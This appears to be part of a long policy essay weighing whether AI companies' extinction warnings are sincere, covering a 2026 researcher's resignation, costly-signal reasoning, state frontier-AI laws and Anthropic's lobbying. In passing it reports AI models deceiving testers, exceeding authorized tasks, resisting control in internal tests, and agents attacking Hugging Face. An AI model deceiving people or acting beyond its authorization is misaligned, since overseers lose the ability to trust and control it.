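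Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the company heads were bluffing, like a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't want. But when *Popular Science* asked him for a short summary, he answered, "They mean well. Most of them." Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, said that many people in AI had been expressing such concerns privately and that the statement let them do so publicly.

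The company heads could sign the statement without agreeing to stop or change anything. Two months earlier, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed Tegmark's letter, which called for their companies to pause for six months. Someone could honestly sign only the statement because he thought that AI might kill everyone but that a pause would only help his competitors. But someone who wanted to look responsible without losing any money would have made the same two choices, so their signatures are weak evidence of what any of them believed.

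The hundreds of academics who signed had no product to promote, so their signatures are better evidence of real concern. Calo objects that they could still gain from convincing the public that their subject is important.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The September 2026 warning came from Jacob Coxon, who was much less powerful. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

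Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. If the companies were exaggerating the danger to sell AI, one would expect these people to sound more alarmed in public than in private.

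*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the researcher thought the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, though he didn't call that work fake. He argued that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. In his view, private companies shouldn't be making that decision alone.

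Coxon told Axios the next day that he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had been at the company for only four months, and that employees own none of their shares until they have stayed for six, so he left without any. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Other researchers who have resigned over safety had usually worked for years and presumably already owned their shares.

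Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, though they gave him at least as much reason to keep quiet as to speak. He stood to gain from his post if frightening people makes AI companies more valuable. But the post accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives, and he wants governments to slow the whole industry down. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that at Stanford in November Coxon proposed that no more than 5 percent of AI computing power should go to training. Such a rule would badly hurt a company whose value depends on building better models.

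Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had no plans to resign, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, also confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

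Hubinger's first sentence might impress an investor. The rest is harder to use in marketing, because customers and investors would learn from it that the company doesn't know how to control the product it is trying to build. Stanciuc describes everyone involved as trapped, because they all appear to believe in the risk but think that stopping alone would leave the technology to whoever worries least.

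Seymour asks why a large company would let a senior employee make such a statement. Perhaps Anthropic agreed with Hubinger, or liked being known as the honest AI company. It would also have looked much worse if it had punished him a day after Coxon accused it of irresponsibility. These reasons could explain why the company tolerated the statement even if nobody planned the exchange.

Coxon later suggested another motive. At Stanford, he said that AI companies give "lip service to slowing down" to appease their employees, who might otherwise leave in large numbers. Good AI researchers are scarce and many of them are worried, so a company that sounds worried may find it easier to hire and keep them. On this account, talking about danger helps the companies because their employees sincerely believe in it.

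### The reaction

Coxon's post had over 150 million views two days after he resigned, according to Fortune (2026). Its reporter, who covers AI every day, complained that such posts leave the public unsettled and unsure what to do next. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Ball reports that when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

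Ball thinks that years of stories about intelligent machines had prepared people to react like this. He was dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims came from, and that most assumed the people making the technology must know best. His complaint about the coverage is fair, and it gives some support to the idea that a warning makes its source look important.

But a company can look important without attracting customers. The computer scientist Cal Newport was furious, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. Sanders wanted to ban what the companies were trying to build. An advertising campaign that drew such responses to an ordinary product would probably be considered a failure.

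Coxon didn't think he had achieved much. "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," he told the audience of about 200 at Stanford. He also told students that those with technical talent had about a year left to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself. Although he had given up a valuable job to criticize these companies, his advice could have helped them recruit, because it made working for them sound like the last chance to matter. This is a small example of the effect Serazio describes, in which a warning helps to sell AI although the speaker doesn't want it to.

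### Who warned before they had anything to sell?

Alexander calls the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". One of his best arguments is that the heads of AI companies were worried about AI before they had companies.

His evidence about Amodei is strong. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others concerned about superintelligence, and the record of the discussion is 62 pages long. OpenAI was founded two years later and Anthropic more than seven years later. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time, and he could hardly have been promoting a product that he would start selling a decade later.

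He continued with the subject at OpenAI. In 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read paper on how AI systems could do unintended harm. In a podcast interview in July 2017, he said he mainly worked on safety, in a team that then consisted of him and Paul Christiano. He was already worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

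That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes Hedley's account in *The New Yorker* of a presentation about avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI companies and an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers this correctly, Brockman saw the talk of catastrophe as a distraction from raising money.

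Altman's record is less reassuring. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He already ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and within months he was working on the plan for OpenAI, which its founders announced that December. In June 2015 he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies." He may have believed both parts of that remark, but it shows that he was thinking about the danger and the business together from the beginning.

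The early dates of these warnings can't settle the matter. In 2013 most people thought powerful AI was science fiction, and those who took it seriously were more likely than others both to fear it and to start a company that builds it. The early warnings show that Amodei didn't make up his fear to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but they don't rule out that he and his colleagues have found the fear useful since.

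Alexander also argues that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which 72 percent wanted to give AI safety research a higher priority. But the survey doesn't compare academics with company employees, so it doesn't show that the two groups are equally worried. It does show that many people worry about AI without being paid by a company like Anthropic, as Bostrom and Rees did before any of these companies existed.

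Some of Alexander's experts are less independent than he suggests. He says that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton had just left Google. Daniel Kokotajlo, another expert he cites, wrote "AI 2027" with Alexander. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

Non-profits that study the danger also have a financial interest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports on an interview with Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the foundation that supported Bostrom's institute under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His foundation has given $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the organizations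 that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

An AI safety researcher at a non-profit may earn more in the future if AI companies become more valuable. This could make her slower to criticize a company whose founders and employees are likely to become donors. But it gives her little reason to call for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would shrink the fortunes that her salary depends on. This conflict of interest should mostly make such researchers too gentle rather than too alarming.

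If talk of extinction sold AI, one would also expect more of the people who sell AI to talk that way. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about the arrival of AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, told *The New Yorker* later that year that the technology was no more mysterious than a microwave oven. Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion, isn't worried either.

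Altman also became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In 2023 he said that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. If frightening investors were profitable, it would be strange for him to stop when he needed more of their money than ever. But Alexander himself says that both companies' warnings grew much more dire in 2026, when they were preparing to sell shares. The attack on Hugging Face and the speed of progress are enough to explain the change, but the timing may lead some readers to suspect a financial motive.

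### How much did the warning cost?

A warning is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would be unlikely to give it. Suppose the head of an AI company would sign a one-sentence warning with probability 0.8 if he believed in the danger. If he didn't, he would still sign with probability 0.6, because signing has no downside and makes him look responsible. His signature then multiplies the odds that he is sincere by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. If we previously thought he was 50 percent likely to be sincere, we should now think he is about 57 percent likely to be.

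Suppose instead that an employee gives up a well-paid job and valuable shares to warn the public. Most sincere people wouldn't do that, because they have families to support or think they can do more good by staying, so the probability that a sincere person would do it might be only 0.2. But an insincere person would hardly ever do it, perhaps with probability 0.01. The warning therefore makes the odds of sincerity 20 times higher, which raises a 50 percent chance that the employee is sincere to about 95 percent.

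With the same numbers, staying in the job is weak evidence of insincerity. A sincere employee stays with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.99, so learning that an employee stayed lowers the probability that they are sincere only from 50 to 45 percent. Critics sometimes ask why people like Hubinger keep working for Anthropic if they believe what they say. That is a good moral question, but we can infer little about his sincerity from the fact that he stays.

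These numbers are invented, and they bear only on whether Coxon is sincere. Even if we were certain that he believed every word, we would still have to ask whether people in his position become frightened mainly when the danger is real. Suppose that 60 percent of researchers like him would become frightened if AI were going to cause a catastrophe, and 50 percent would if it weren't, because working with powerful models all day is unnerving either way. Then learning that he is sincerely afraid should multiply our estimate of the odds of catastrophe by only 1.2, which would raise a 5 percent risk to about 6 percent.

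Coxon's resignation is closer to a warning that requires personal sacrifice than to one that requires none, though his OpenAI shares and his sudden fame make the sacrifice a little smaller than it looks. Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. According to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to take back such shares after the agreements became public, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known it would when he refused.

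Companies can also do things that cost them money. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

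A company that only pretended to worry would have been tempted to release the model, since it had already paid for the training and its competitors weren't waiting. Holding the model back is therefore some evidence that OpenAI's concern is sincere, but a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because customers don't want a program that deceives them or does things they haven't authorized. OpenAI also had reason to avoid another scandal so soon after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. And the delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale in November. Critics who remember GPT-2 may add that shelving a model also attracts press coverage, although a report that the model failed its tests reflects poorly on the company.

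Employees' private views should be better evidence than company announcements. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others think training should stop. This supports Coxon's claim that people inside the companies are more frightened than they sound in public, and fits what Hendrycks said in 2023.

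Views that reach a reporter are no longer entirely private, however. Axios also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. Someone who thinks the warnings are advertising could argue that a company would like investors to hear that its models are "far more powerful", and that Anthropic's shares had begun trading five days earlier. But investors would also learn that the company may be unable to sell its best product. Both companies responded in ways that would be unusual for a company trying to raise its share price: OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold models back.

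### Does fear sell AI?

Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't think fear attracts ordinary customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The commercials show people using AI to organize a book club, write a child's fan letter or compose a eulogy, and he describes none that mentions the end of the world. Serazio would answer that the frightening and friendly messages work together, because the first show that AI is powerful and the second show that it is safe to use at home.

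OpenAI's reported revenue shows no sign that the September warnings brought in customers. Fortune wrote in December that *The Wall Street Journal* had reported revenue running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Flat sales could have many causes, including competition from Anthropic and the delayed model, so they don't prove that fear puts customers off. But they are some evidence against the claim that the most widely read AI warning ever was also a successful advertisement.

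The case that these warnings help AI companies is stronger when it comes to investors. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the warnings of 2023. Ten weeks after Coxon's post, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 17 percent on the first day (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). At the very least, investors still bought shares after a senior researcher said that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

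But investors had a more ordinary reason to buy, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Investors have also backed AI without believing the warnings. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, although Bezos, its chairman, thought fears of an AI takeover were overhyped. Nvidia's market value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, under its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's rise shows that a company can get very rich from AI without giving warnings. The warnings may still have affected investment, since Nvidia would profit from other companies' hype whatever Huang said.

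Anthropic's share price since the offering is also weak evidence of whether fear helps or hurts AI companies. It fell below the offer price within a week, around the time of the Axios report about frightened employees, but by 4 December it was about 45 percent above the offer price. People could cite the fall to argue that fear hurts AI companies, or the recovery to argue that it helps them. A better test would compare the change in AI companies' share prices from just before to just after unexpected warnings with the change at similar companies that the warnings don't concern. Nobody could do this directly for Coxon's post, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when he wrote it.

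## Are the warnings a way to shape regulation?

Even if fear doesn't sell AI, it could help a company get the laws it wants. Critics disagree about whether AI companies want strict rules that shut out rivals or self-regulation that keeps government away. The lobbying record of most large companies fits the second accusation much better. Anthropic's record is mixed, because it has backed laws that bind it but also drafted a weak federal bill.

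### What each accusation predicts

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that talk of catastrophe can justify licences, legal thresholds based on computing power, and expensive compliance procedures. Depending on their design, such rules may favour established companies over small developers and open-source projects. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects nearly the opposite, that companies talk about future dangers so that they can claim to be the only people able to control what they have made.

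A company that blocks a law can't use it to crush small competitors, so the same lobbying can't easily achieve both. The company could still prefer to have no law but, if politicians insist on acting, settle for one that hurts its rivals more than itself.

We would expect a company that wanted to shut out rivals to lobby for licences and audits, accept high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small firms. A company that wanted to keep government away would praise voluntary promises, fight penalties, and ask Congress to override state laws without putting much in their place. A company that was sincerely worried would accept rules that cost it money and let outsiders enforce them. Its lobbyists would also ask for the same things in private as its chief executive does in public, which we can sometimes check against leaked documents.

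### How strict rules can help a company

Regulatory capture is a real and well-studied problem. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. The board that regulated American airlines, for example, let no new companies into the main business of flying between large cities for 40 years after 1938.

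A company can also benefit from regulation without controlling the regulator. Economists describe a strategy called raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden because its competitors will suffer more from it.

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for audits, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1 percent of sales for a company with annual sales of $10 billion, but half of sales for a start-up with $20 million. If five such start-ups close and the large company picks up half of their combined sales, it gains $50 million a year. At a profit of 40 cents on the dollar, it earns an extra $20 million, which leaves it $10 million a year better off after the cost of compliance.

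Now suppose the law exempts companies with sales below $500 million. The start-ups pay nothing and stay open, and the large company is $10 million worse off. So whether a safety law is likely to shut out competitors depends partly on whom it exempts.

The people who campaign for such a law may be sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, while the bootleggers sold more illegal alcohol when the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the two groups didn't have to meet.

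A company may stand to gain from regulation even when the danger is real, as with tobacco. Smoking kills, and health campaigners supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over American cigarettes. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported it too. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for other brands to win customers from the market leader.

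The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in June 2023, describing the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. His warning is fair, but it also applies to his own side. Some people oppose AI laws because they sincerely value free enterprise, and Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI start-ups, makes more money if those people win.

### Who has to obey the state laws?

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. Smaller developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Training on that scale is so expensive that the law would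 cover few start-ups.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

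So the heaviest duties fall on the companies whose leaders give the warnings, and a typical start-up has none. This is strong evidence against the idea that these laws exist to protect those companies from small competitors. However, the threshold doesn't fully protect smaller companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer just above the threshold would spend 2 percent of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.015 percent, based on its annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026. The laws could also hurt start-ups indirectly if they led a large company to stop giving away models that start-ups build on.

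The laws put little burden on the large companies. They mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and the leading companies had already published such rules. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes that quarter. Someone who suspects the industry of wanting to regulate itself could reasonably say that the states have turned self-regulation into law. But a company can no longer quietly abandon its safety rules, as it could when they were voluntary.

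### Self-regulation from Asilomar to the White House

Scientists have regulated themselves successfully before. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. For riskier experiments, they recommended sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

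The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines the next year. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject, but many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The disaster the scientists had feared never happened, and the institutes gradually relaxed the guidelines.

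Asilomar shows that researchers can warn about their own work, pause it and agree on sensible precautions. It also shows that self-regulation can prevent legislation, which was a relief to the biologists. But most of them depended on public grants, which the government could withhold from anyone who broke the guidelines. They also lost little by waiting a few months, whereas an AI company spends investors' money and may lose its lead in that time.

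Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same place in January 2017. Participants discussed a long list of principles, and the institute kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of participants supported. Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and even Yann LeCun endorsed them. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI that improves itself should be subject to strict controls. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the signatories followed the principles, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

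Governments then began to ask AI companies for promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their models before release, let outsiders look for flaws, and protect the models from theft. Eight more joined in September. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly shown they were doing to keep these commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent overall and only 17 percent for protecting models from theft. A company could have good security and keep the details secret, so a low score doesn't prove that it broke its promise, but it does mean the public had no way to tell whether it had.

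At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI announced it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its precautions were good enough. It argued that if it alone stopped, less careful developers would set the pace.

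That argument may well be right, but it is also the best argument against relying on voluntary promises. If each company keeps its promise only while its competitors behave, one reckless company can release all the others from theirs. A sincere executive therefore has a good reason to ask for a law, which would bind competitors too.

Anthropic's latest voluntary measure gives six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI, access similar to an employee's so that they can monitor the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can't veto the METR team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The political scientist Dave Karpf had already objected to the comparison when Amodei proposed the idea in September. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank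 regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can tell the public about a danger, but it can't fine anyone or stop a release.

### The lobbying record

The best evidence for the accusation of regulatory capture is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said Congress should set up an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away. Licensing can keep newcomers out, although Altman added that the law shouldn't hold back smaller companies and open-source projects.

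But that June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 to weaken the European Union's AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose system like GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The final law didn't automatically treat such systems as high-risk. A week after the Senate hearing, Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took back the remark within days. A company can consistently want licences for dangerous future models and light rules for GPT-3. But OpenAI's private lobbying concerned a law that was being written, while the licensing agency was only a proposal.

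By 2025 Altman had dropped the licensing proposal. In March OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring the government's approval before a release would be "disastrous". This is much what one would expect from a company trying to avoid regulation, rather than one that wanted licences to shut out rivals.

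California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk, who owned a competitor, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it applied only to the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

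SB 1047 exempted small companies, so people who suspect regulatory capture can argue that large companies didn't support it because it gave them no real advantage. But if the large companies had wanted a law that hurt small ones, they could have campaigned to remove the exemption. Instead, they tried to stop the whole bill.

Anthropic took a position in between. It asked for amendments that weakened the bill, including one that largely prevented the state from suing a developer before any harm had occurred. After the legislature accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He gave his account in a post on X, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese. He writes that he expected Newsom to veto the bill unless at least one big AI company stopped opposing it, so he spent weeks drafting compromises and trying to win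 the others over. He also writes that an investor threatened him for it and that safety campaigners attacked him.

Nobody outside those conversations can check all of this, but it fits what happened. The large companies kept opposing the bill after the amendments, and Newsom vetoed it. The amendments also suited Anthropic, which would have had to obey the law. The company's behaviour is therefore consistent with both a sincere attempt to save the bill and an attempt to make it less burdensome for itself.

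Anthropic's later positions are easier to interpret. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. *In 10 years, all bets are off*, a news report from that June, quotes Amodei calling this "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-moving technology. He proposed a federal law requiring developers to be open about their safety tests. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state regulation. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, while OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European rules.

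In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for what he called a frenzy of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Amodei was right about the wording of the law. Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had argued that 50 different state laws would burden a growing company, but that argument supports a good federal law and doesn't show that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture.

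Political spending doesn't fit his theory either. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others started Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group opposing Leading the Future. If the industry as a whole were using fear to get strict laws, its largest political fund would be unlikely to try to defeat the legislators who write them.

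Anthropic's support for export controls on advanced chips is a better example of the company asking for a rule that hurts its competitors. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for tighter limits on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. These limits would directly hold back the Chinese companies that give away the best open models, and would do Anthropic almost no harm. Amodei argues that a dictatorship with powerful AI would be a grave danger, and many people who don't work for an AI company agree. But the limits serve Anthropic's interests as well as fitting its warnings, so we can learn little about its sincerity from its support for them.

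### Anthropic and Congress in 2026

Amodei asked for stronger rules as 2026 went on. Quartz reports that his January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", recommended laws requiring openness, along with the export controls. In June he wrote that openness was no longer enough. He wanted independent experts to test powerful models, as inspectors test aircraft, and the government to be able to block those that failed. He said Anthropic had been cautious about regulation earlier because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Under Anthropic's own early safety rules, he said, requirements that turned out not to matter could take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't covered.

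The proposal summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would exempt small developers much as the states do. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. A fine of even 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $680 million, far more than New York's $1 million. The company also said that Congress shouldn't override state laws on these risks unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal.

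Congress was already discussing that exchange. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with a provision that would override some state laws. Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the provision was narrowed. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act.

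On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended one.

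*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills required outside evaluators and overrode the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Anthropic's let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, who had written about the House draft in July, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's bill also required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it didn't require the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it. Hashim credits Anthropic's bill with better provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

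According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", its June proposal. That is hard to accept because in June Amodei had written that the government should authorize and inspect any private evaluators, and his company had opposed overriding state laws in exchange for anything weaker than its own proposal.

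Aviation also shows the risk of letting companies choose who checks them. The American aviation regulator, which Amodei holds up as a model, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI evaluator that certifies itself and depends on the developer for its fees would have a similar conflict of interest.

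Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered the critics after the leak. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that the draft put only some of the company's ideas into legal language, and that Anthropic would revise the part about state laws. Cimino defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

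According to 凤凰网, Amodei took responsibility for the draft in his December post. He admitted that it went too far in overriding state laws and shouldn't have looked like a complete bill. He said he hadn't read it because the company wasn't yet seriously trying to pass it. He also defended involving the courts, arguing that an agency that can block anything it likes often becomes lax, and that having to justify itself to a judge makes it more rigorous. This may be true of some agencies, but it doesn't explain why the bill let evaluators certify themselves.

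The leaked bill supports the accusation that Anthropic is trying to keep government away. The bill would have helped the company little against small competitors but protected it a good deal from state legislatures and federal officials. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had treated it arbitrarily. Fear of the government is a more sympathetic motive than greed, and it could exist alongside a real fear of AI. Still, the private text was weaker than the public proposal, as one would expect if the company's warnings were partly for show.

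Amodei's public demands kept growing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but thinks nobody should let the industry police itself, least of all the company that is winning. He notes that Amodei's worries didn't lead him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

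*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a second part of the essay, published on 30 November, in which Amodei proposes five kinds of rules. Developers would have to assess their own risks, submit to compulsory tests and audits, give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, wait between rounds of using AI to build better AI, and hold back unsafe models. Amodei now says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), from the conservative website The Patriot Post, asks who would benefit most from such rules.

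Compulsory waiting would probably not help the leading company much, because the leader would have to stop first while its competitors used the time to catch up. But if Anthropic feared that a competitor was about to overtake it, a rule that slowed everyone down would be more attractive. The other four kinds of rules would cost a company of its size very little compared with its revenue, unless a regulator blocked one of its models.

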